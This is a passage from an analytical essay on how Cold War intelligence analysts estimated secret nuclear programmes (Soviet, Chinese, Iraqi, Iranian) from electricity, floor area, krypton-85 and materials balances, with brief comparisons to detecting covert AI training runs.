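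Bukharin (2004), in *Understanding Russia's Uranium Enrichment Complex*, reports that replacing diffusion with centrifuges cut the electricity used for Soviet enrichment by a factor of ten while capacity grew two- to threefold. The energy per SWU therefore fell 20- to 30-fold. If Soviet diffusion used 2,400 kWh per SWU, as American diffusion did, the centrifuges used 80–120 kWh. If it used more, the centrifuge figure would be proportionally higher. Later Russian and Western centrifuges use around 50 kWh per SWU.

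A pilot plant with about 2,400 centrifuges began operating at Novouralsk in 1957, before the *Ogonëk* picture appeared. It could produce only about 1,500 SWU a year. In August 1960 the Soviet government decided to build a full-scale plant there. According to Podvig, this plant had 700,000 centrifuges and a capacity of about 0.72 million SWU a year, which raised the site's total capacity by 40%.

The new plant could add 40% to the output of the Soviet Union's best-known enrichment site, but no estimate based on power could have revealed it. At 80–120 kWh per SWU, the plant needed 7 to 10 MW. Its machines were early ones, so it may have needed two or three times as much, but that would still have been well within Reeves's 150 MW margin of error for the site.

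Satellite photographs of the buildings did not reveal the Soviet switch to centrifuges either. Engineers put the first production centrifuges inside an existing diffusion building, and later refitted whole diffusion halls with them, stacking the machines in several layers. Centrifuges also suit small secret plants because they need little power and cooling.

In July 1964 American analysts judged that significant Soviet production of enriched uranium by centrifuge was unlikely, because the Soviet diffusion complex was so big. Their reasoning was sensible, since a country with a much better method would hardly be expected to keep building diffusion plants, but the Soviet Union did. At Zelenogorsk it started diffusion machines in October 1962 and centrifuges in June 1964, and it kept adding both until 1970.

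How wrong the analysts were in 1964 depends on whose dates are right. Bukharin writes that the full-scale plant at Novouralsk opened in stages from 1962 and was complete by 1964. In that case, centrifuges already supplied about an eighth of Soviet capacity when the estimate came out. Podvig dates the three stages to 1964–66, so large-scale production would have barely begun. On his dates, the judgement was roughly true when the analysts made it but badly out of date two years later.

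American analysts were slow to recognize that the Soviet Union was enriching uranium with centrifuges. A Top Secret document from September 1969, described in NonPro Archive's *Soviet Nuclear Program* (2023), still treats Soviet centrifuge work as speculative experimentation. By then, the large centrifuge plant at Novouralsk had been running for at least three years, and its operators had begun replacing diffusion machines with more centrifuges. A second plant, at Zelenogorsk, was approaching its design capacity of about 1 million SWU a year.

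Soviet officials had worked to keep their interest in centrifuges secret. German and Austrian scientists captured after the war had helped develop the centrifuge, and one of them, the Austrian engineer Gernot Zippe, went home and patented a version of the design in the West. Nikolai Sinev, the chief Soviet centrifuge designer in the 1950s, later wrote that the atomic ministry considered this plagiarism but chose not to protest, because a complaint would have revealed that the Soviet Union cared about centrifuges. Bukharin quotes another veteran of the programme who was still bitter that secrecy had prevented the Soviet Union from patenting its own invention abroad.

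Western governments therefore knew that efficient centrifuges were possible, but not that the Soviet Union had hundreds of thousands of them working. Those centrifuges changed the conversion from electricity to enriched uranium by a factor of 20 to 30. AI training would match that improvement in a little over two years if better chips and methods together made it 4.2 times as efficient each year.

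### An estimate that would have gone from too high to too low

As a site switched to centrifuges, its power consumption fell while its output rose. An analyst watching only the power could easily have mistaken this for a cut in production, especially since a cut was expected. Capacity kept growing even though, according to Bukharin, the Soviet military's need for newly enriched uranium did begin to decline in the mid-1960s.

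Novouralsk in 1971 shows how this would have affected an estimate. Podvig gives the site 4.88 million SWU a year from centrifuges and 1.3 million from its last diffusion plant. If the centrifuges used 100 kWh per SWU and the diffusion machines used 4,400, as in 1962, the site would have drawn about 700 MW, a little less than in 1959. The diffusion plant would have used more than 90% of that power to do about a fifth of the enrichment.

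For 1971, an analyst who still used the American figure of 2,400 kWh per SWU would have calculated an output of 2.6 million SWU, 2.4 times lower than the true figure of 6.2 million. The same assumption made the result for 1957 3.7 times too high. An analyst who knew the real efficiency of Soviet diffusion would have been even further off for 1971, with an estimate of 1.4 million SWU, less than a quarter of the true output.

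By the late 1980s, Soviet enrichment capacity had reached about 20 million SWU a year. Using only centrifuges, at 100 kWh per SWU, this would take about 230 MW, a quarter of what Novouralsk alone had used in 1959. An analyst who assumed that the 230 MW powered gaseous diffusion would estimate a capacity of well under a million SWU a year.

The American estimates from 1954 to 1969 are too early to demonstrate this reversal, so it remains an inference from the history of the plants. That history shows that an estimate based on power use and diffusion would have changed from too high to too low, probably in the late 1960s. Analysts in the 1970s and 1980s could have avoided the underestimate if they had learned about the centrifuges from another source.

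### How much the Soviet Union made in the end

The Soviet Union stopped producing highly enriched uranium in 1988. Podvig estimates that by then it had made 1,250 tonnes at 90% enrichment, plus or minus 120. He didn't use electricity figures at all. He added up what each plant could do in each year, from Russian memoirs, company histories and data on the machines, and arrived at about 400 million SWU in total. He then took away the work that had gone into other products:

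| Use of separative work | Million SWU |
|---|---|
| Fuel for power reactors, including exports | 107 |
| Fuel for submarines, warships and icebreakers | 28.5 |
| Medium-enriched fuel for research reactors | 0.5 |
| Left for weapon-grade uranium | 264 |

This method also uses subtraction, but it works much better than subtracting known uses from a national electricity supply because two-thirds of the total went to weapons. A 5% error in the 400 million changes the remainder by less than 8%. Most of Podvig's 120-tonne margin comes from uncertainty about when the operators upgraded each plant. Uncertainty about the tails is about 40 tonnes, which adds little to the margin because he combines the two as independent errors.

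The supply of uranium also supports the total. To make 1,250 tonnes of enriched uranium from uranium that had been through the plutonium reactors, the plants would have needed about 280,000 tonnes of feed. The reactors must have used about that much to produce the Soviet Union's plutonium up to 1988. There was therefore enough feed, though this doesn't prove that the plants enriched all of it.

The second is a 1993 remark by Viktor Mikhailov, Russia's atomic energy minister. Russia had agreed to sell the United States 500 tonnes of highly enriched uranium from weapons, diluted into reactor fuel, and Mikhailov said this was "somewhere around 40 percent" of what Russia had. That implies a stock of about 1,250 tonnes, or between 1,110 and 1,430 tonnes if the share was anywhere from 35% to 45%. His figure leaves out uranium that the Soviet Union had already used up in reactors and weapons tests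 or lost in processing. Podvig's figures suggest that this came to roughly 55 tonnes by 1993, so Mikhailov's remark implies total production of about 1,300 tonnes, well inside Podvig's range.

The 1961 estimate succeeded when the Soviet Union had probably made 62 tonnes, about 5% of what it eventually produced. By mid-1966 the share was still only about 14%. The analysts had good power figures for the years when the plants made relatively little, and most of the uranium came later, from centrifuges they didn't know about. Podvig calculates that centrifuges did about 70% of all Soviet separative work up to 1988.

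An analyst who counted only the diffusion plants would have estimated a total of about 120 million SWU. Reactor fuel, naval fuel and exports used 136 million, so the Soviet Union would have appeared to have no weapon-grade uranium, and the analyst would at least have known that something was missing. The first public hint came in 1968, when the Soviet government offered to enrich uranium for foreign customers. France signed a contract in 1971, and by the end of 1988 Western Europe had bought 40 million SWU, about three times as much as all the Soviet plants had produced by the time of the 1961 estimate.

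## Other secret programmes estimated from energy and materials

American analysts measured the power use of the Soviet enrichment plants well but had trouble converting it into an estimate of uranium production. In five other programmes, different steps of the estimate went wrong, and in two of those, nobody found the plant from its electricity use.

### China's first bomb

China began building a gaseous diffusion plant at Lanzhou, on the Yellow River, in 1958, using a design and machines from the Soviet Union. An American U-2 photographed the site in September 1959, when the main building was nearly finished on the outside but had no power supply. The Soviet Union withdrew its experts in August 1960. *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 13–2–62* (1962) judged that the plant, if it was a diffusion plant, probably couldn't make weapon-grade uranium before 1965.

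Flights in March and June 1963 gave the analysts much more to measure. *Communist China's Advanced Weapons Program* (1963), a joint estimate by the American intelligence agencies, describes two power lines from a coal-fired station in the city, one of them apparently complete, and a half-built hydroelectric plant nearby. Only two of a probable 38 transformers stood beside the main building. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Lanzhou Nuclear Fuel Complex*, analysts estimated that the plant could receive about 100 MW, based on the transformers at its substation and the spare capacity of the city's power station. The cooling towers and the size of the building were consistent with that estimate.

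They also measured the building, which was about 580 metres long and 46 metres wide. They estimated that it had room for 1,800 compressor stages, while a plant making weapon-grade uranium needed about 4,000. They concluded that the building could make only reactor fuel and that China would have to add a second building, which would fit inside the fence, to make weapon-grade uranium. They expected that to happen in 1966 at the earliest, and more likely in 1968 or 1969.

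The analysts therefore expected China's first bomb to use plutonium. They had found what they took to be a small plutonium reactor at Baotou in Inner Mongolia, and calculated that it could supply a test in early 1964 if everything went well. They added that China might have another reactor they hadn't found, so they couldn't rule out a test at any time.

In August 1964 new photographs showed that a test site at Lop Nor, in China's western desert, would be ready in about two months. The CIA's *The Chances of an Imminent Communist Chinese Nuclear Explosion* (1964) acknowledges that it would be odd to finish a test site with no bomb to test. But it concludes that the test would probably come after the end of the year, because it judges the Lanzhou plant incomplete and finds no other source of enough material. The analysts thus trusted their material estimate over a direct sign of an approaching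 test. Others in Washington gave the test site more weight. According to Burr (2014), in *The United States and the Chinese Nuclear Program, 1960-1964 Part II*, the State Department publicly announced on 29 September that a Chinese test was coming.

China exploded its bomb on 16 October, and the debris in the atmosphere showed that it contained enriched uranium.

Two weeks later Thomas Hughes, the State Department's head of intelligence, sent the secretary of state a list of possible explanations. In *The Chinese Test*, Hughes (1964) wrote that experts had found ways the single building at Lanzhou could have made the uranium, but that these were "only just feasible". The Soviet Union might have supplied it, though China had publicly accused the Soviet government of refusing to hand over even a sample bomb. A second diffusion plant would have needed about 100 MW, which was hard to reconcile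 with what the Americans knew of the Chinese grid. Hughes thought a hidden electromagnetic plant was more likely.

The Defense Intelligence Agency's *An Assessment of the Chicom Ability to Produce and Deliver Nuclear Weapons* (1964) suggests the operators might have run the uranium through Lanzhou in batches, feeding the product back in for further enrichment. By February 1965 the agencies had settled on a combination of two plants. The CIA's *Communist China's Advanced Weapons Program* (1965) says that Lanzhou most likely enriched the uranium partway and an electromagnetic plant finished the enrichment.

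No such plant appears in the Chinese record. *China's Fissile Material Production and Stockpile* (Zhang, 2017) uses Chinese publications to reconstruct what happened at Lanzhou, and its dates show that the American ones were badly wrong.

| Date | American judgement | What was happening at Lanzhou |
|---|---|---|
| July 1963 | No weapon-grade uranium before 1966 | The first group of machines had been running since April |
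| August 1964 | Plant incomplete, test unlikely before 1965 | Weapon-grade uranium since 14 January, first bomb core made in May, all machines running since July |
| February 1965 | Another plant probably finished the enrichment | Lanzhou had produced 90% uranium by diffusion alone |

The first estimate's earliest date was two years too late, and its more likely date was four to five years too late. The analysts were also wrong about the plutonium. Zhang lists only two Chinese reactors that made plutonium for weapons, neither at Baotou, and the first didn't start until October 1966. China had stopped work on that reactor to concentrate on Lanzhou.

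The power estimate is surprisingly close to Lanzhou's design capacity. At 8,800 kWh per SWU, the rate worked out above for the Soviet plant at Novouralsk in 1957, a supply of 100 MW gives about 100,000 SWU a year, and Zhang puts the design capacity at 100,000. The Soviet rate is a sensible one to use because the Soviet government had sold China diffusion machines it had just retired. Some of the agreement must be luck, since 100 MW was what the grid could supply, not what the plant drew. The plant also took until 1975 to reach its design capacity. Zhang cites a 1971 estimate by the physicist Ralph Lapp that it began by producing about 136 kg of weapon-grade uranium a year, which takes only about 26,000 SWU.

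The mistake was in the number of stages, which limits how pure the product can get, whereas power limits how much separative work a plant can do. Going from natural uranium to 90% raises the ratio of uranium-235 to uranium-238 about 1,260-fold. If each stage raises it by 0.43%, the most that diffusion allows, that takes at least 1,660 stages, even with no product drawn off. A plant designed to waste as little work as possible needs about twice as many, and real barriers don't reach the theoretical limit, so 4,000 was a reasonable requirement. The figure of 1,800 was doubtful because it came from dividing floor area by the assumed size of a machine nobody had seen.

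The official Chinese history supports this reading. Its account of the plant, translated in the Foreign Broadcast Information Service's *Selections From 'China Today'* (1988), mentions several thousand pieces of main equipment in several sizes. It doesn't give the number of stages, but several thousand pieces fits badly with 1,800 stages. The history also explains some of the speed. Under the Soviet start-up plan, the product would have come too late for a test in 1964. Chinese engineers recalculated the plan, divided the machines into nine groups, and drew off weapon-grade uranium once the fifth group was running, which saved half a year.

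The analysts also misjudged whether the plant was running. Hughes writes that it looked complete and ready in photographs from September 1963, but that analysts again decided it was idle because of "equally reasonable arguments". Heat would have been better evidence. *China's HEU and Plutonium Production and Stocks* (Zhang, 2011) reports that a U-2 with infrared equipment confirmed in December 1964, two months after the test, that Lanzhou was operating.

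Hughes correctly doubted that a second diffusion plant existed, because the grid could hardly have powered it. China's second plant, at Heping in Sichuan, did not start until 1970. What was known about the grid was enough to argue against a large unknown load, but not to determine what the known plant was doing.

### Centrifuge plants too small to notice

In December 1959 an official of the US Atomic Energy Commission warned that an unfriendly country such as China might one day buy gas centrifuges on the open market. The National Security Archive's *Early Atomic Energy Commission Studies Show Concern over Gas Centrifuge Proliferation risk* (2012) reproduces his memo. He assumed that China wouldn't have diffusion technology for many years, but workers at Lanzhou installed their first diffusion machines 20 days later. He still had reason to worry about centrifuges, and the commission asked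 its contractor at Oak Ridge how easily a country could hide a centrifuge plant.

A contractor had under two weeks to prepare *Production of Enriched Uranium for Nuclear Weapons* (Levin, Batch and Von Halle, 1960). The report describes a plant that would make 50 kg of highly enriched uranium a year, enough for at least one bomb. It considers two kinds of centrifuge. The first was an existing German design. The second, which the contractor thought would take three years to develop, was an improved version of the one Gernot Zippe had brought back from the Soviet Union.

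| | German machine | Improved Zippe machine |
|---|---|---|
| Centrifuges needed | 2,400 | 1,200 |
| Separative work per machine | 3.6 SWU a year | 7.2 SWU a year |
| Power for the plant | about 3 MW | 1 MW |
| Ground area | about half an acre | about a quarter of an acre |

Levin and colleagues concluded that hiding such a plant "should present no problems". A building three or four storeys high would attract no attention in an industrial area, and diesel generators could supply the power if the owner didn't want a line from the grid. A year's waste would fit in three steel cylinders inside the building. They thought West Germany or Sweden could have a bomb in about five years without outside help, while Egypt or Cuba would need eight and would have to buy most of the equipment abroad.

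In a second study, *Nth Power Evaluation*, Levin, Powers and Von Halle (1964) took account of three years of American centrifuge development. They estimated that a plant with the same output would need 0.5 to 8.4 MW, depending on the machine, and that one with ten times the output would need 2.9 to 21 MW. They thought an advanced industrial country could hide even the larger plant. In less developed countries, they thought foreign purchases were more likely than electricity use to reveal a plant, and they listed items that would together suggest a centrifuge plant. A country without its own uranium would also have to import ore, and inspections of that trade could probably prevent a secret plant.

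The 1964 study was also poorly informed about the Soviet Union, the country with the most centrifuges. It presumes that the Soviet programme had ended when the German scientists went home, though it notes a recent report from Zippe that work had resumed. The Soviet government had already decided in 1960 to build a plant with 700,000 machines.

The prediction that small plants would be hard to find proved right, but the power estimates were far too high for later centrifuges. The two 1960 plants would each produce 8,640 SWU a year. At 3 MW, a plant would use about 3,000 kWh per SWU, which is worse than mature American diffusion, and at 1 MW it would use about 1,000. Later centrifuges need only 50 to 100 kWh per SWU, so a plant with the same output would draw 50 to 100 kW, 30 to 60 times less than the 3 MW estimate. That estimate was reasonable for the German machine, but anyone searching for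 secret plants with a 3 MW load would have missed more efficient plants.

The National Security Archive compares the small centrifuge plant with diffusion plants that drew hundreds or thousands of megawatts. This makes the centrifuge look more efficient than it was in 1960, because the diffusion plants enriched far more uranium. The early centrifuge plant needed little power mainly because it was small, and centrifuges became efficient only with later machines.

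A typical centrifuge plant uses about 160 watts per square metre, compared with about 10,000 for a diffusion plant, according to *The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation* (Wood, Glaser and Kemp, 2008). A restaurant or canteen uses a similar amount to the centrifuge plant, so infrared images can't pick the plant out. Leaked uranium gas is also hard to detect, because most of the pipes are below atmospheric pressure and hardly anything escapes. Inspectors would have to be within a few kilometres to detect it, so they would need to know roughly where to look. Wood and colleagues estimate that a secret plant for turning reactor-grade uranium into weapon-grade could fit in a building of 500 square metres. At 160 watts per square metre, it would draw 80 kW.

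AI hardware is much more like the diffusion plants than the centrifuge plants. The 10 MW data centre that Koopmanschap and Barten describe houses its computers in about 2,000 square metres, which works out to about 5,000 watts per square metre. A builder can spread the chips out, but all the heat still has to leave the site. To be as inconspicuous as a centrifuge plant, an AI project would have to be tiny, at least until chips improve as much as centrifuges did.

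Iran's programme is the best-known test of the 1960 prediction. Iran received its first centrifuge drawings and parts in 1987 from the Pakistani metallurgist A. Q. Khan's network. In August 2002 an exiled opposition group revealed that Iran was building a plant at Natanz, and in February 2003 Iran confirmed that it was building two there. By then the programme had run in secret for more than 15 years, though American intelligence had detected parts of it during the 1990s.

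People who knew about the Natanz centrifuge plant revealed it before its halls held any working machines, so its electricity use could not have given it away. Iran first ran a complete group of 164 centrifuges in April 2006, and before that it had tested only small amounts of uranium gas. A power estimate can detect a programme only once it is using power, which for a centrifuge plant may be years after the decision to build it.

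Wood and colleagues conclude that inspectors should track the uranium that goes into centrifuges, starting at the factories that convert it to gas, because they can't expect to detect centrifuge plants directly. Scher and Thiergart make much the same argument for tracking AI chips from the factory.

### Iraq's electromagnetic plant

Hughes had wrongly suspected that China had an electromagnetic plant, and remarked that such a plant could go undetected. Iraq built one in the 1980s, and it went undetected.

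The machines, called calutrons, turn uranium into a beam of charged atoms and bend it with a large magnet. Uranium-235 atoms are lighter and curve slightly more, so they land in a different collector. The United States used calutrons at Oak Ridge to enrich the uranium for the Hiroshima bomb, then shut most of them down because diffusion was much cheaper. The magnets, heaters and pumps use a great deal of electricity to produce very little enriched uranium.

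Iraq chose the method after Israel bombed its Osirak reactor in 1981. Much of the technology had been public for decades, and Iraqi factories could make most of the parts. At the main production site, Tarmiya, north of Baghdad, Iraq planned to install 90 separators and produce about 15 kg of weapon-grade uranium a year. It was also building a twin plant farther north, at Ash Sharqat.

Tarmiya could draw on a substation of about 150 MW, but the substation stood several kilometres away and fed the plant through a buried cable, so no power supply was visible from above. The site also had no security fence of its own, because it lay inside a larger military zone. An analyst who relied on power lines to recognise an enrichment plant, as the Americans had done in the Urals, would have missed it.

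Iraq's total electricity use did not reveal the plant either. Peak demand before the 1991 war was roughly 5,000 MW, so the plant's full load of 150 MW would have been about 3% of it, at a time when the country was building many new factories. The plant probably never drew that much. Only eight of its 90 separators were working when the war began, and they would have needed about 13 MW if consumption was proportional to the number of separators running.

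Western governments didn't estimate this load because they weren't looking for it. They watched Iraq's purchases abroad, which pointed to centrifuges. Iraq did have a centrifuge project from 1987, and according to Wood and colleagues it tested a modified European design just before the war. Few analysts expected a country to choose a method that the United States had dropped in the 1940s. International inspectors were visiting Iraq's declared nuclear centre at Tuwaitha, but their job was to check the reactor fuel there, not to search other buildings.

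The programme was discovered because Iraq lost the war. A defector described it in 1991, and in June inspectors photographed trucks carrying large calutron parts away from a military base while Iraqi soldiers fired over their heads. Iraq admitted to the programme in July. The programme had enriched little more than a kilogram of uranium, none of it to near weapon-grade.

Even if somebody had found the load, an analyst would have overestimated the plant's output. A 150 MW supply running all year delivers about 1.3 billion kWh. At half a million kWh per kilogram, the figure for mature American diffusion, that would suggest 2.6 tonnes of weapon-grade uranium a year, about 175 times the 15 kg the designers intended. Soviet centrifuges would have led to an underestimate instead.

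### Soviet plutonium and krypton-85

Plutonium production leaves a trace that is hard to hide. A reactor makes plutonium inside uranium fuel, and splitting uranium atoms also produces krypton-85, a radioactive gas. The gas stays in the fuel until a reprocessing plant dissolves it to extract the plutonium. Krypton hardly reacts with anything, so Cold War plants released it through their chimneys. The gas mixes through the hemisphere's atmosphere within a year or two, so air samples taken outside the Soviet Union contained some Soviet krypton-85.

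Princeton University researchers used this in the 1980s to put a limit on how much plutonium the Soviet Union had made. The calculation is another form of the subtraction method:

*Soviet plutonium = (krypton-85 ever released − releases from everyone else) ÷ krypton-85 per kilogram of plutonium*

To get the first term, they started with the krypton-85 in the air and added back what had decayed. Half of it decays every 10.8 years, so by 1985 only about 15% of a release from 1955 was left. The last term comes from reactor physics. Making a kilogram of weapon-grade plutonium means splitting a little over a kilogram of uranium, and about 0.3% of those splits produce krypton-85, which gives roughly a gram of krypton-85 per kilogram of plutonium. This ratio varies far less than an enrichment plant's kilowatt-hours per SWU, because it depends on nuclear physics and how long the fuel stays in the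 reactor, not on how well engineers built the machines.

Subtracting other countries' releases was harder. British and French plants reprocessed large amounts of fuel from civilian power stations, which releases much more krypton per kilogram of plutonium than weapons fuel does. The United States kept its plutonium production secret until the 1990s, so outsiders had to estimate that too. A 5% error in the world total would change the Soviet figure by 10% if the Soviet Union had released half of all the krypton, and by 20% if it had released a quarter.

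The Soviet remainder also included gas from civilian and naval fuel. Counting the whole remainder as weapons production gives an upper bound on plutonium for weapons, provided that the other countries' releases aren't overestimated. The estimate excludes plutonium in undissolved fuel.

Historians of the Russian reactors later estimated that they had produced about 145 tonnes of weapon-grade plutonium, give or take 8 tonnes. This figure can't be used to check the krypton estimates directly, because it covers production up to 2010, when Russia shut its last production reactor, while the krypton estimates stopped a quarter of a century earlier and were meant as upper limits. The krypton method's main advantage was that Soviet secrecy about buildings, power lines and machines didn't affect it. AI training releases nothing comparable. Its heat leaves the site, but a short distance away it can't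 be distinguished from heat from other sources.

### Iraq's missing weapons materials

After the 1991 war the UN Security Council required Iraq to give up its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and sent inspectors to check. The inspectors drew up balances for each kind of material:

*unaccounted for = imported or produced − declared as used − verified as destroyed*

One of these gaps exposed Iraq's biological weapons programme. Iraq had imported tonnes of growth medium, the nutrient in which laboratories grow bacteria, and said it was for hospitals. By 1995 inspectors couldn't account for about 17 tonnes, far more than Iraqi hospitals could have needed. That July Iraq admitted that it had produced anthrax and botulinum toxin in bulk before the war.

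That success probably made the later gaps look more sinister. In January 2003 the chief inspector, Hans Blix, told the Security Council that an Iraqi air force document recorded 13,000 chemical bombs dropped between 1983 and 1988, during the war with Iran. Iraq had declared that it used 19,500. The missing 6,500 bombs would have held about 1,000 tonnes of chemical agent. Blix warned in February against concluding from such figures that the weapons existed, though he couldn't rule it out. The American and British governments presented gaps like this as evidence of hidden arsenals, and invaded in March.

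The Iraq Survey Group, an American-led team of over a thousand people, then searched the country. It reported in 2004 that it had found no stockpiles, only a small number of old chemical shells that had been lost or abandoned. It concluded that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical weapons in 1991, and it found no sign that production had resumed. Iraq had done much of this destruction in secret and kept poor records, so it couldn't prove afterwards what it had destroyed.

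The arithmetic of the balances was mostly sound, but it was a mistake to read the remainder as a stock of weapons. The remainder was the sum of everything the inspectors couldn't document, including lost paperwork, spillage, failed batches, quantities that officials had exaggerated to please their superiors, and weapons that soldiers had fired or destroyed without recording it. A country would have left a gap whether it had secretly kept its weapons or destroyed them carelessly, so finding a gap does little to show which happened.

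Even careful owners have gaps in their accounts. When the US government published its plutonium accounts in 1996, 2.8 of about 111 tonnes were unaccounted for. That is enough for 350 bombs at the 8 kg that the International Atomic Energy Agency allows for a first bomb, but nobody took it as evidence of a secret American arsenal. Most of the difference came from measurement errors and from plutonium stuck in pipes and waste. The AI chips with no known owner and a 1% error in a national electricity balance are gaps of the same kind.

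To show that production took place, an analyst needs evidence that would be unlikely if it hadn't. The growth medium was stronger evidence than the bombs because Iraq's claim that it was for hospitals couldn't explain the quantity. But it only showed what Iraq had done before 1991 and didn't establish what Iraq still had in 1995. For a suspected training run, comparable evidence might be a building that gives off heat day and night and has no plausible customers.

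### The cases nobody knows about

All these programmes became public through events other than the estimates. China tested its bomb, exiles named the Iranian site, Iraq lost two wars, and the Soviet Union collapsed. The list leaves out programmes that are still hidden, and any small one that a country closed quietly while keeping its archives shut. Known cases therefore can't show how often analysts catch secret programmes in time. If analysts know of ten programmes and caught four in time, their success rate looks like 40%, but it is 20% if another ten were never discovered.

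Successful estimates may also be missing from the record. Governments don't usually publish an accurate estimate while its sources are still useful, and a state that abandons a project after a private warning has no reason to mention it. Historians are also drawn to surprises. The choice of document matters too. In China's case, the US Air Force had dissented from a draft estimate in December 1962 and predicted a Chinese test in 1963 or 1964. The table therefore shows how estimates can fail, but it can't be used to calculate the probability that the next one will fail.

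| Case | What analysts had to go on | Size and direction of the error | Step that failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| China, 1964 | Floor area, transformers, power lines | Weapon-grade uranium came 2 years before the earliest date and 4–5 before the likely one | Judging the number of stages, and whether the plant was running |
| Small centrifuge plants | Design studies from 1960 and 1964 | The 3 MW of 1960 was 30–60 times too high for later machines | Finding the plant, since exiles revealed Iran's |
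| Iraq before 1991 | Purchases abroad and visits to declared sites | Missed entirely, with a supply of about 150 MW | Finding the load, and expecting the right technology |
| Soviet plutonium | Krypton-85 in the air | Unknown, because the estimates were ceilings for an earlier date than the 145-tonne total | None shown, though the subtraction is the weakest |
| Iraq after 1991 | Import, production and destruction records | Too high, with about 1,000 tonnes of chemical agent in one gap and no stockpile found | Treating a gap in the records as a stock |
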